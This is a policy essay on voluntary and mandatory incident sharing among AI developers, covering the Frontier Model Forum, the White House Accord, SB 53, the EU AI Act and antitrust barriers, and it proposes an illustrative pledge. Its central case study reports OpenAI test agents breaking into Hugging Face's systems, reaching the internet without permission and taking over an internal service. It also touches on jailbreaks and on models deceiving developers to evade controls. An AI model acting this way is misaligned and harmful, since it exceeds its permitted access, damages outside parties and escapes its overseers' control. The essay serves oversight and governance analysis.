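Companies offered things they lost little by sharing, but that did not ensure that anyone used them. The antibody makers and Gilead dealt with named companies that had factories and a reason to want the information. The Open COVID Pledge was open to everyone, and its organisers could not know whether a particular manufacturer needed any of the 500,000 patents. C-TAP had secured 12 technologies by late 2022 and found a manufacturer for one. Limiting what was shared probably helped too, because the antibody makers could list what they needed in three categories and leave out everything that might affect prices.

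The value of legal protection is harder to judge. Some of the collaborations began before the department had approved them, though the promise of a quick review may already have reassured the companies' lawyers. Clear legal terms were not enough, since C-TAP offered proper licences and still attracted almost no companies. Because there were so few arrangements, and several of these features occurred together, nobody can say how much each one mattered.

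The information that companies lost least by sharing was also less valuable to the public than the ability to make a proven vaccine. Cueni argued in January 2023 that moving from voluntary sharing to a "coercive" system would be "seriously dangerous", because companies would not invest if governments could remove their patent rights (reported in Millard, 2023). His objection is strongest when a government changes the rules after a company has invested. It is weaker against the condition Medicines Law & Policy proposed, because a company that knows the terms before accepting public funds can turn the money down.

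## What AI developers have promised to share with one another

AI developers have an arrangement similar to the antibody makers' exchange. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that train the most capable AI models, signed a voluntary agreement to tell one another about certain dangers. Since then, the European Union and California have begun to require developers to report serious incidents to officials, and in September 2026 six companies signed a safety accord at the White House. By then, such promises could be judged against a real emergency, because in July AI models that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

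A developer with bad news can tell a rival, a regulator or the public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes sharing with rivals, which is continuous, mutual and based on trust, from reporting to a regulator, which follows a particular event, goes one way and is usually compulsory. A public statement also reaches rivals, but the company can include only what it is willing to let everyone read, including attackers.

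| | What developers share | With whom | Trigger | Deadline | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum agreement, March 2025 | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Other members | None; sharing is continuous | None announced | Nobody named |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Ideas for standards and best practices | Other signatories | None; regular meetings | None for sharing | An auditor and a board committee at each company, for internal controls only |
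| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Discovery of an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, in force for these models since August 2025 | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Awareness of an incident | "Without undue delay"; two to 15 days under a voluntary code | The European Commission, which can impose fines |

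### The Forum's agreement

Developers had made vaguer promises to share before. In 2023, companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to share information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to "work toward information sharing", which did not commit them to share any particular information with anyone.

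The Forum then spent about a year with its members' experts and lawyers, working out what they could exchange. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- vulnerabilities, such as "jailbreaks", which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model
- "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons, hacking, or acting without human direction.

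Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use what they receive only for safety and security. The forum lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. The antibody makers had set similar limits on their exchange.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's SpaceX and the chipmaker Nvidia, which both signed the White House Accord, are not members, and neither is any Chinese developer. In February 2026 the Forum said it would try sharing information with non-members, starting with other leading developers, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*.

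In the same update, the Forum reported that its members had "successfully shared" the information the agreement covers, including collections of jailbreaks, and had used it to make their models safer. It did not give the number of warnings, describe any case or say how quickly any warning arrived. In June its director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee that the mechanism was in place. For now, outsiders have only the account of the Forum, which runs the scheme. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since attackers could use a published jailbreak. But the Forum could publish a yearly count of warnings, and members' average time to send them, without revealing anything attackers could use.

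Under the announced terms, a member that discovers a serious problem may tell the others, but it doesn't have to, and there is no deadline. The Forum wants to keep this kind of sharing separate from compulsory reporting, because companies would tell their rivals less if doing so could create a legal duty to tell a regulator. That is probably true, and it may help explain why all the members were willing to sign. But because sharing is voluntary, the agreement is weakest in an emergency, when a company has the most to lose by admitting what went wrong.

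### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

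1. Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems.
2. An internal team to check that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor.
4. An independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the other three and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

None of these commitments involves sharing information with a rival. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, but Mascellino mentions no promise to warn one another about incidents. The Accord created no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

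The companies' promises had no dates at first. The government's AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and agreed a timetable with the companies on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

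Even so, these promises will be easier to check than those in the Joint Statement, because each company will either have hired an auditor by February or not. But the auditor will examine a company's controls over its own models, so a company could pass every audit without warning a competitor.

The regular meetings might eventually fill this gap. On 3 December, officials and companies also discussed recent discoveries by AI companies that affect cryptography, and repeated the government's view that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". So the group already discusses particular dangers as well as general standards, at least when the government has a position to share.

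### Reports to governments

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Loss of control of a model, and theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), count only if someone dies or is injured. The only other incidents covered are harm from a catastrophic risk and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

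The EU's rules cover more. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the code sets deadlines for a first report of an incident: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

Neither law requires a developer to warn its rivals, or requires officials to pass warnings on. California exempts the reports from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Confidentiality probably makes companies more candid, but a developer may not hear about a reported weakness that its own systems share.

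### Whether companies kept the 2023 promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked the earlier White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in documents that the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. A company scored a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what the question described. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

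The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, averaging 17%. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the individual company scores it reports fit the lower figure. Scores on sharing information varied greatly between the four questions.

| Question about sharing | Companies that scored a point, out of 16 |
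|---|---|
| Has the company joined or set up a forum or mechanism for sharing? | 16 |
| Does it share information with other companies? | 9 |
| Does its forum or mechanism share information on risks? | 7 |
| Does it share non-public information with governments? | 2 |

All 16 companies met the easiest requirement by joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Wang and colleagues found no clear evidence that members used the consortium to share information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic, which had agreed to let the institute test their models directly, scored a point for sharing with governments.

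The scores may be too low, since companies had mostly not promised to publish what they did, and a confidential warning would leave no public trace. They may also be too high, because most of the seven points for sharing information on risks went to companies largely for belonging to the Frontier Model Forum. At the end of 2024, the Forum had not yet signed its sharing agreement and had only arranged some early briefings, for example on jailbreaks that Anthropic had published.

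The six Forum members had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. As with the Joint Statement, this doesn't show that promising changed anyone's behaviour. The first seven companies to sign scored higher than those that joined two months later, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

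*MIT Technology Review* had reached a similar view of the sharing promise in an article that Wang and colleagues cite. The magazine asked the first seven signatories what progress they had made after a year, and six replied. It found evidence of work on testing and safety research, but less evidence of information sharing.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report within six months of making a promise, explaining what they did about each part and whether they would have done it anyway. The Forum published an update in February 2026, 11 months after its agreement, but covered neither point in detail.

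### Who told whom about the July intrusion

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, its public statement (OpenAI, 2026), and *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, a summary of an OpenAI conference talk by the programmer Willison (2026). The entries on Hugging Face's announcement also draw on its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

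| Date in 2026 | Who told whom | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | OpenAI told JFrog, a software supplier, about a flaw its models had exploited before the intrusion | Private |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was responsible, and said it had told law enforcement | Public |
| 16 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask about the intrusion | Private |
| 20 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its models were probably responsible | Private |
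| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | Public |
| 28 July | OpenAI said it was notifying the owners of other services whose accounts its models had used | Public, about private notices |
| 5 August | OpenAI described the events at Black Hat, a security conference | Public |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report | Public |

Hugging Face learned who was behind the intrusion about nine days after it began. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, a Tom's Hardware article that relies on a *Wall Street Journal* report, puts the delay at roughly ten days. For most of that time OpenAI did not know either, since it noticed the suspicious activity in its own systems only on 19 July. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

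OpenAI discovered partly by accident that it and Hugging Face were investigating the same incident. According to Willison, OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel some login credentials it had found during its investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs of trouble. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw models communicating with one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, staff found that models had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI told the supplier on 6 July and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that it could have responded earlier to some of these signals.

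A warning to other developers would have been most useful in those weeks, before anyone outside OpenAI was harmed. The Forum's agreement covers dangers such as models acting on their own in unexpected ways. But the managers responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand what the models were doing, so they had little to share. Research funders' rules that took effect only after an emergency was declared had a similar weakness.

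It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion to a government. Nobody was hurt, so in California it would probably count only as a case of a model deceiving its developer, if at all. In Europe, companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, but the AI Act applies to models that companies put on the market, and an unreleased research model did most of the damage. OpenAI's July statements do not mention a report to either authority.

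### Whether rivals were warned

The public record does not show whether OpenAI warned any rival privately before its announcement on 21 July, or gave rivals more detail afterwards than it gave the public. OpenAI's July statements, the summary at the start of its technical report and Willison's timeline mention Hugging Face, suppliers and outside advisers, but no other developer. The Frontier Model Forum's channel is confidential, so a warning could have gone through it without appearing in the public record. *FMF Information Sharing*, on the Forum's website, lists three documents, all from before the intrusion.

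Some people in the industry clearly felt they had not been told enough. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were publicly demanding details. OpenAI replied that it would publish a technical report "for everyone" but did not say when. Hugging Face's head, Clément Delangue, wanted OpenAI to release the details for others in the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Five days after its first report, Fortune wrote that OpenAI was under pressure from "just about everyone in the AI industry" to share its lessons. This suggests that no private channel had satisfied the demand, although some of those asking may have worked for companies outside the Forum.

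The full report appeared 36 days after the first announcement. The delay is partly understandable, since OpenAI was still reconstructing what a large number of AI agents had done, and a hasty account could have been wrong. But other companies were running their own tests in the meantime. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) noted that even when the report came out, OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

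OpenAI did let outsiders examine what its models had done. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack. The three investigators had access to more than a thousand complete records of the agents' work and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text.

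Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or the earlier incidents in training. Their report is good evidence of how the models behaved, but it can't confirm when OpenAI's staff knew about the problem or whom they told. The main source for that is still OpenAI's account.

The Forum's agreement could not have helped Hugging Face directly, because Hugging Face is not a member. During the attack, Hugging Face also lacked access to models more than it lacked information. It tried to analyse the records of the attack with two of Anthropic's models, which refused because the material contained real attack commands, so it used a Chinese model that anyone can download. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved security teams wider use of its models. If OpenAI had done so before July, Hugging Face might have had a second option during the attack.

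Other developers had incidents like OpenAI's. Anthropic disclosed four cases between 30 July and 9 September in which its models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. Meta had reported an incident by 6 August, and Google confirmed in September that its models had entered real companies' systems. Mascellino briefly covers the Anthropic and Meta cases but does not mention whether either company told its rivals before telling the public.

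The order of these announcements suggests that OpenAI's public admission may have prompted other developers to check their own tests. If so, the admission partly served the purpose of a private warning, though only after the damage at Hugging Face. These disclosures led the companies to promise in the Accord to keep models from hacking outside systems, but each remained free to decide whether to tell the others.

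## Whether an advance pledge would make AI developers share in a crisis

The case for an AI version of the Joint Statement is that companies can act faster in an emergency if they have already agreed what to share. It depends on five premises:

1. Developers delay mainly because nobody has settled who may share what, and less because their interests conflict.
2. The companies that sign control what they promise.
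3. The recipients can use what they get.
4. The information is safe to share.
5. The law allows it.

The pandemic provides some evidence on each premise. Whether the premises hold also depends on what developers promise. They would give up much less by warning a rival about a failed safeguard than by halting work on a model, and a warning would raise fewer legal problems.

### Permission and rivalry

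AI developers have said they are unsure what they may share. In 2024 Anthropic asked US regulators to explain which kinds of safety cooperation antitrust law permits. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of an antitrust investigation can deter companies from cooperating, even if they would probably win. Publishers did not have this worry about removing their paywalls in 2020, and the largest did so quickly.

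Developers also share some interests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive urges every developer to act as if the Hugging Face intrusion had happened to it, because similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (*OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

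But the pandemic also showed that permission to share achieves little when sharing helps a competitor. Researchers were free to release their trial data, and drug companies could share their manufacturing know-how through an existing pool, yet most did not. AI developers compete at least as hard. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work.

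Admitting a failure also puts a developer at a disadvantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He sees this as a way to raise standards everywhere, and it may be. But it also means that developers compete for staff on their safety records, so a company that tells rivals about a failure gives them something to use against it. A full account of an incident could also reveal what an unreleased model can do, or how the company trains and tests its models.

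Developers have much less reason to hide an outside attacker's methods, or a flaw in software they all use, than to hide their own mistakes. They may need only clear permission and a list of people to call before they share that kind of information. To get companies to disclose their own mistakes, a pledge would also have to attach consequences to staying silent.

### What a developer can promise alone

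AI developers would have more control over what they promised than the signatories of the Joint Statement had. Journals and funders promised preprints, but only authors could post them. A developer holds its own test records, employs the people who read them and can send a warning without asking anyone outside the company. There are also few developers to recruit, and the pandemic showed that a handful of large organisations can deliver most of a pledge's benefit.

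Under an advance pledge, a company could still report only what its staff had noticed, and OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face intrusion about a week late. The pledge also would not cover developers that had not signed it.

Developers have less control over the outcome when they promise to slow down, because a pause by one company achieves little if the others carry on. Most existing proposals for advance commitments have this problem.

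| Proposal | Trigger | What a developer would do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | A "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does | Stop competing with that project and start helping it |
| Coordinated pausing (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) | A model fails tests for dangerous capabilities | Pause work on that model and similar ones; other developers do the same once told |
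| Anthropic's offer, 2026 | Other leading developers verifiably slow down or pause | Slow down or pause as well |
| Amodei's plan, September 2026 | None; it would apply all the time | Admit outside evaluators, then agree common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress |

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Felstead objects that OpenAI has not defined which projects count as safety-conscious or how close to building such systems they must be. The Joint Statement's promise about future outbreaks also left its terms undefined.

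Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett were more exact in *Coordinated pausing*. In their scheme, as Felstead summarises it, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and a developer whose model fails pauses training and release and holds back related research. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models while someone investigates and adds safeguards. Work resumes only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The scheme therefore cannot work without prompt information-sharing.

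Anthropic made its offer in an essay on AI systems that design their own successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) sets out the offer's conditions. Several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, would have to stop on the same terms and be able to check on one another. Anthropic accepts that someone must also decide what starts and ends a pause and who settles disputes. It acknowledges that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical skill to decide when a model is too dangerous to build.

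An earlier appeal without such arrangements failed. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking all developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead puts this down to each company's doubt that the others would follow. Most signatories also had no power to pause a training run.

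By November 2026, Amodei was proposing legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves, though he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Even he, one of the main advocates of voluntary coordination on pace, evidently did not think it was enough. A promise to send a warning is much easier for one company to keep than a promise to coordinate on pace.

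### Whether a warning would be useful

A rival developer is better able to use shared findings than WHO was in 2020, when journals sent it more manuscripts than it could handle. The rival runs similar tests on similar models and employs people who can check for the same fault. Scientists likewise made quick use of the coronavirus genome because vaccine developers already knew what to do with a sequence. After OpenAI's announcement in July, other developers disclosed incidents of their own.

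However, unlike a genome, a record of what hundreds of AI agents did over several days has no standard format. A competitor that received only the raw files might not finish reading them before the emergency ended, and one that received only a single sentence might not know what to look for.

If every member of an industry group reported every trick that got past a model's safeguards, companies could miss urgent warnings among the routine ones. A pledge for emergencies therefore needs a separate channel, with a named person at each company who has to read its messages.

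Governments could also receive warnings and pass them to companies outside the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own group. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July 2026 would set up a voluntary reporting system for AI safety incidents, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Amodei welcomes White House steps towards an incident hotline with China, which might carry warnings to Chinese developers, none of which belongs to the Forum.

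Even a clear warning may change nothing, because a promise to share does not oblige the recipient to act. Alaga and Schuett's proposal would require other developers to pause, which would give a warning more force but create the legal problem discussed below.

### Dangerous details

Sharing data as widely as possible was sensible for most coronavirus research, where the main danger was that a finding might be wrong. In AI, a report can be dangerous because it is correct and complete. Attackers could use a working method for getting past a model's safeguards as soon as they saw it, and a list of questions that got a model to help with a biological weapon would be worse.

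Still, much of the information in a useful warning is safe to share. A developer checking its own tests needs to know which barrier failed and what traces to look for, but often doesn't need the attack code. Companies already exchange information about computer attacks, and the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets them do so without antitrust liability, as ArcaMax notes. Medical researchers also had ways to limit access during the pandemic, such as secure online workspaces for patient records.

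Restricted sharing is harder for outsiders to check, and a developer could withhold an embarrassing fact by claiming it was too dangerous to share. Surgisphere similarly cited confidentiality agreements when it refused to show auditors its hospital records. An independent person with access to everything could tell whether a fact was dangerous or merely embarrassing.

COVID-19 is therefore a poor model for how widely to share, but its lesson about speed still applies. Sharing with a small group makes it easier to move quickly, because a company can send a rough early warning and correct it the next day without the error reaching the press.

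### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, an approach called the rule of reason, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. Felstead thinks exchanging incident reports and testing one another's models are unlikely to raise serious concerns, but warns companies against sharing prices, release dates or product plans.

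Pausing is riskier, and how much riskier depends on which of Alaga and Schuett's four versions the companies choose:

- If each company decides for itself, under public pressure alone, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If the companies sign a contract to pause, a court may treat it as an illegal limit on output.
- If each company separately hires the same auditor, whose findings trigger the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend but still lets one company's failed test hold back another's product.
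- If a law requires the pause, companies that obey it do not break antitrust law.

Felstead points out that firm commitments, duties to notify and penalties for cheating would make a pause more likely to hold, but would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead says courts might be more lenient with AI developers, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought their products. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

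### The September 2026 lawsuit

On 12 September Amodei published his call for developers to slow AI progress, and conceded that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that he wanted the US government to mediate or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but replied that the company did not need to wait for "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work.

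On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They also present his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent.

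A complaint is only one side's case, and executives can publicly support an idea without having agreed to carry it out together. The lawsuit also concerns the pace of development, so it does not directly threaten a company that warns a rival about an incident. But its treatment of the waiver request could make companies less willing to ask for clearance the way the antibody makers did, because a plaintiff might use the request against them.

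The government was also more open to such requests in 2020. In 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of AI companies that wanted both more regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration later called their request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

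These critics were responding to a request to let AI developers slow development together. A senior US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about safety cooperation in general before deciding whether it was a problem (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). A detailed proposal limited to incident warnings would give them a specific plan to assess.

### Guidance or an exemption

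In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' views on agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. It had asked whether the law should treat such agreements as ordinary safety cooperation or give them special protection. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Only one of the seven answers it quotes left room for an exemption.

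One expert cited a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Others expected Congress to write a poor exemption, or one that technology would soon make obsolete. One respondent objected to weighing safety against competition at all, and thought the Supreme Court's decision on the engineers might forbid it. Two suggested business review letters, the kind of clearance the antibody makers received, and one of them stressed that replies should be prompt.

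The Chamber asked the experts about slowing development, which is a harder case than incident warnings. If most saw no need for an exemption there, they would presumably see even less need for one covering only warnings. The lawyer Evan Miller likewise argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

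The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already offers partial protection. Companies that notify the government of a joint research venture can limit any damages to the actual loss, instead of three times that amount. Felstead thinks much joint safety research would qualify, though a pause probably would not. The antitrust agencies' general guidelines on collaboration between competitors dated from 2000 and stopped applying in 2024. In July 2026 the agencies were still working on an update, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

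Some members of Congress had begun drafting an exemption before the lawsuit. An amendment by Representative Bob Latta would have protected companies that exchanged information about AI security risks in good faith. It also covered exchanges meant to coordinate delays that reduce those risks (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). Senators tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

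In July 2026 Latta and three other members, from both parties, proposed a separate bill. A summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), lists strict conditions. Price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts would stay illegal. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action and prove that the protection applied to them.

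A software industry group that supports the bill lists loss of control over AI among the risks the bill covers, in a press release from Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026). Schnabel and Crane (2026) argue in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* that the bill would stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation. Schnabel heads the Law Reform Institute, which also supports the bill.

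The sponsors modeled the bill on the 2015 cybersecurity law, but ArcaMax reports that political objections have delayed a long-term renewal of that law. Companies that rely on such an exemption could lose it later.

US law therefore probably already allows developers to exchange narrow warnings. An international pledge would also have to satisfy authorities elsewhere, including the European Union's antitrust chief, who argues that competition reduces the risks of AI.

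### Industry pledges without penalties

Companies may break a promise even when they could lawfully keep it. A well-known example is Responsible Care, a programme that the US chemical manufacturers' association adopted after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to improve their safety and environmental performance, but in its early years the programme had no outside audits or strong penalties.

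*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, found that members had reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, found that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants whose owners had not joined.

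Every company that joins such a programme shares in the industry's better reputation, so the least careful members can benefit from the others' work without making an effort themselves. AI developers could benefit from a safety pledge in the same way. The industry association later required certification by outside auditors, and neither result shows how well the programme worked after that.

The comparison with AI is imperfect, because cutting pollution costs money every year, while sending a warning costs little and is rarely necessary. But pollution is easier to measure. US factories had to report their toxic releases to the government, so researchers could test whether the chemical companies kept their promise. Outsiders can't tell when an AI developer has failed to send a warning. Medical journals are a more hopeful precedent, because far more authors released their data when a journal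 required it for publication.

### An illustration: a pledge for one kind of incident

The following pledge is an illustration, and no company or government has proposed it. It covers only incidents in which an AI model gets out of the environment where its developer is testing or training it.

| Element | Terms |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Any employee finds that a model has used a network, account or computer system that it had no permission to use, whether or not it did any harm |
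| Content | The date, the barrier that failed, the signs to look for and whether the problem is continuing. No attack code, training methods, release dates or prices |
| Recipient | A named person on call at each signatory, and the owner of any outside system that the model entered |
| Deadline | 24 hours for the owner of the outside system and 48 hours for the other signatories, with corrections to follow |
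| Legal cover | A business review letter, obtained in advance, for exactly this list of information. Each company decides alone how to respond, and nobody promises to pause |
| Check | An outside evaluator at each company compares its internal incident records with the warnings it sent, and publishes the number of late and missing warnings every year |

The check is based on a proposal by Amodei, who wants every leading developer to give evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has already begun working with some such evaluators. Each of the other signatories would have to give an evaluator enough access to find incidents the company had not reported.

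OpenAI's timeline for the summer of 2026 shows how much a pledge's usefulness would depend on what triggers it. If the pledge had applied only to confirmed break-ins at other organisations, OpenAI, which noticed the suspicious activity in its systems on 19 July, would have had to give its warning by 21 July. It told the public that day anyway, so rivals might have gained nothing from the pledge.

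The broader trigger would have applied on about 26 May, when one of OpenAI's teams saw models reaching the internet without permission. Other developers would have heard by 28 May, six weeks before the intrusion began. If that team had failed to report it, the discovery on 5 July that models had taken control of an internal software service would have required a warning by 7 July, four days before the intrusion. An early warning to rivals might not have protected Hugging Face, since OpenAI knew about these events and continued its tests, but it could have led other developers to check their own tests sooner.

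Models may often break small rules during tests, so the broader trigger could produce so many warnings that the people on call begin to ignore them. Limiting the pledge to serious cases would reduce the number of warnings, but someone would again have to judge which cases are serious. That kind of judgement failed at OpenAI in June, when staff let a test continue despite an alarm.

Lawyers could also weaken the pledge, because a warning is a dated record that the company knew about a problem, and someone who is later harmed could use it in court. Companies might respond by writing warnings too vague to act on, or by discouraging staff from recording incidents at all. The evaluator could report vague warnings but might never discover that staff were being discouraged from keeping records. The business review letter would not help, because it deals only with antitrust, and even there it would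 not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.

The only penalty for breaking such a pledge is bad publicity. Signatories could agree to stop sending warnings to a company that repeatedly broke its promise, but that would leave the company's models less safe, and a court might see the agreement as a boycott. Developers that never signed would face no penalty, and would hear of an incident only when it became public.
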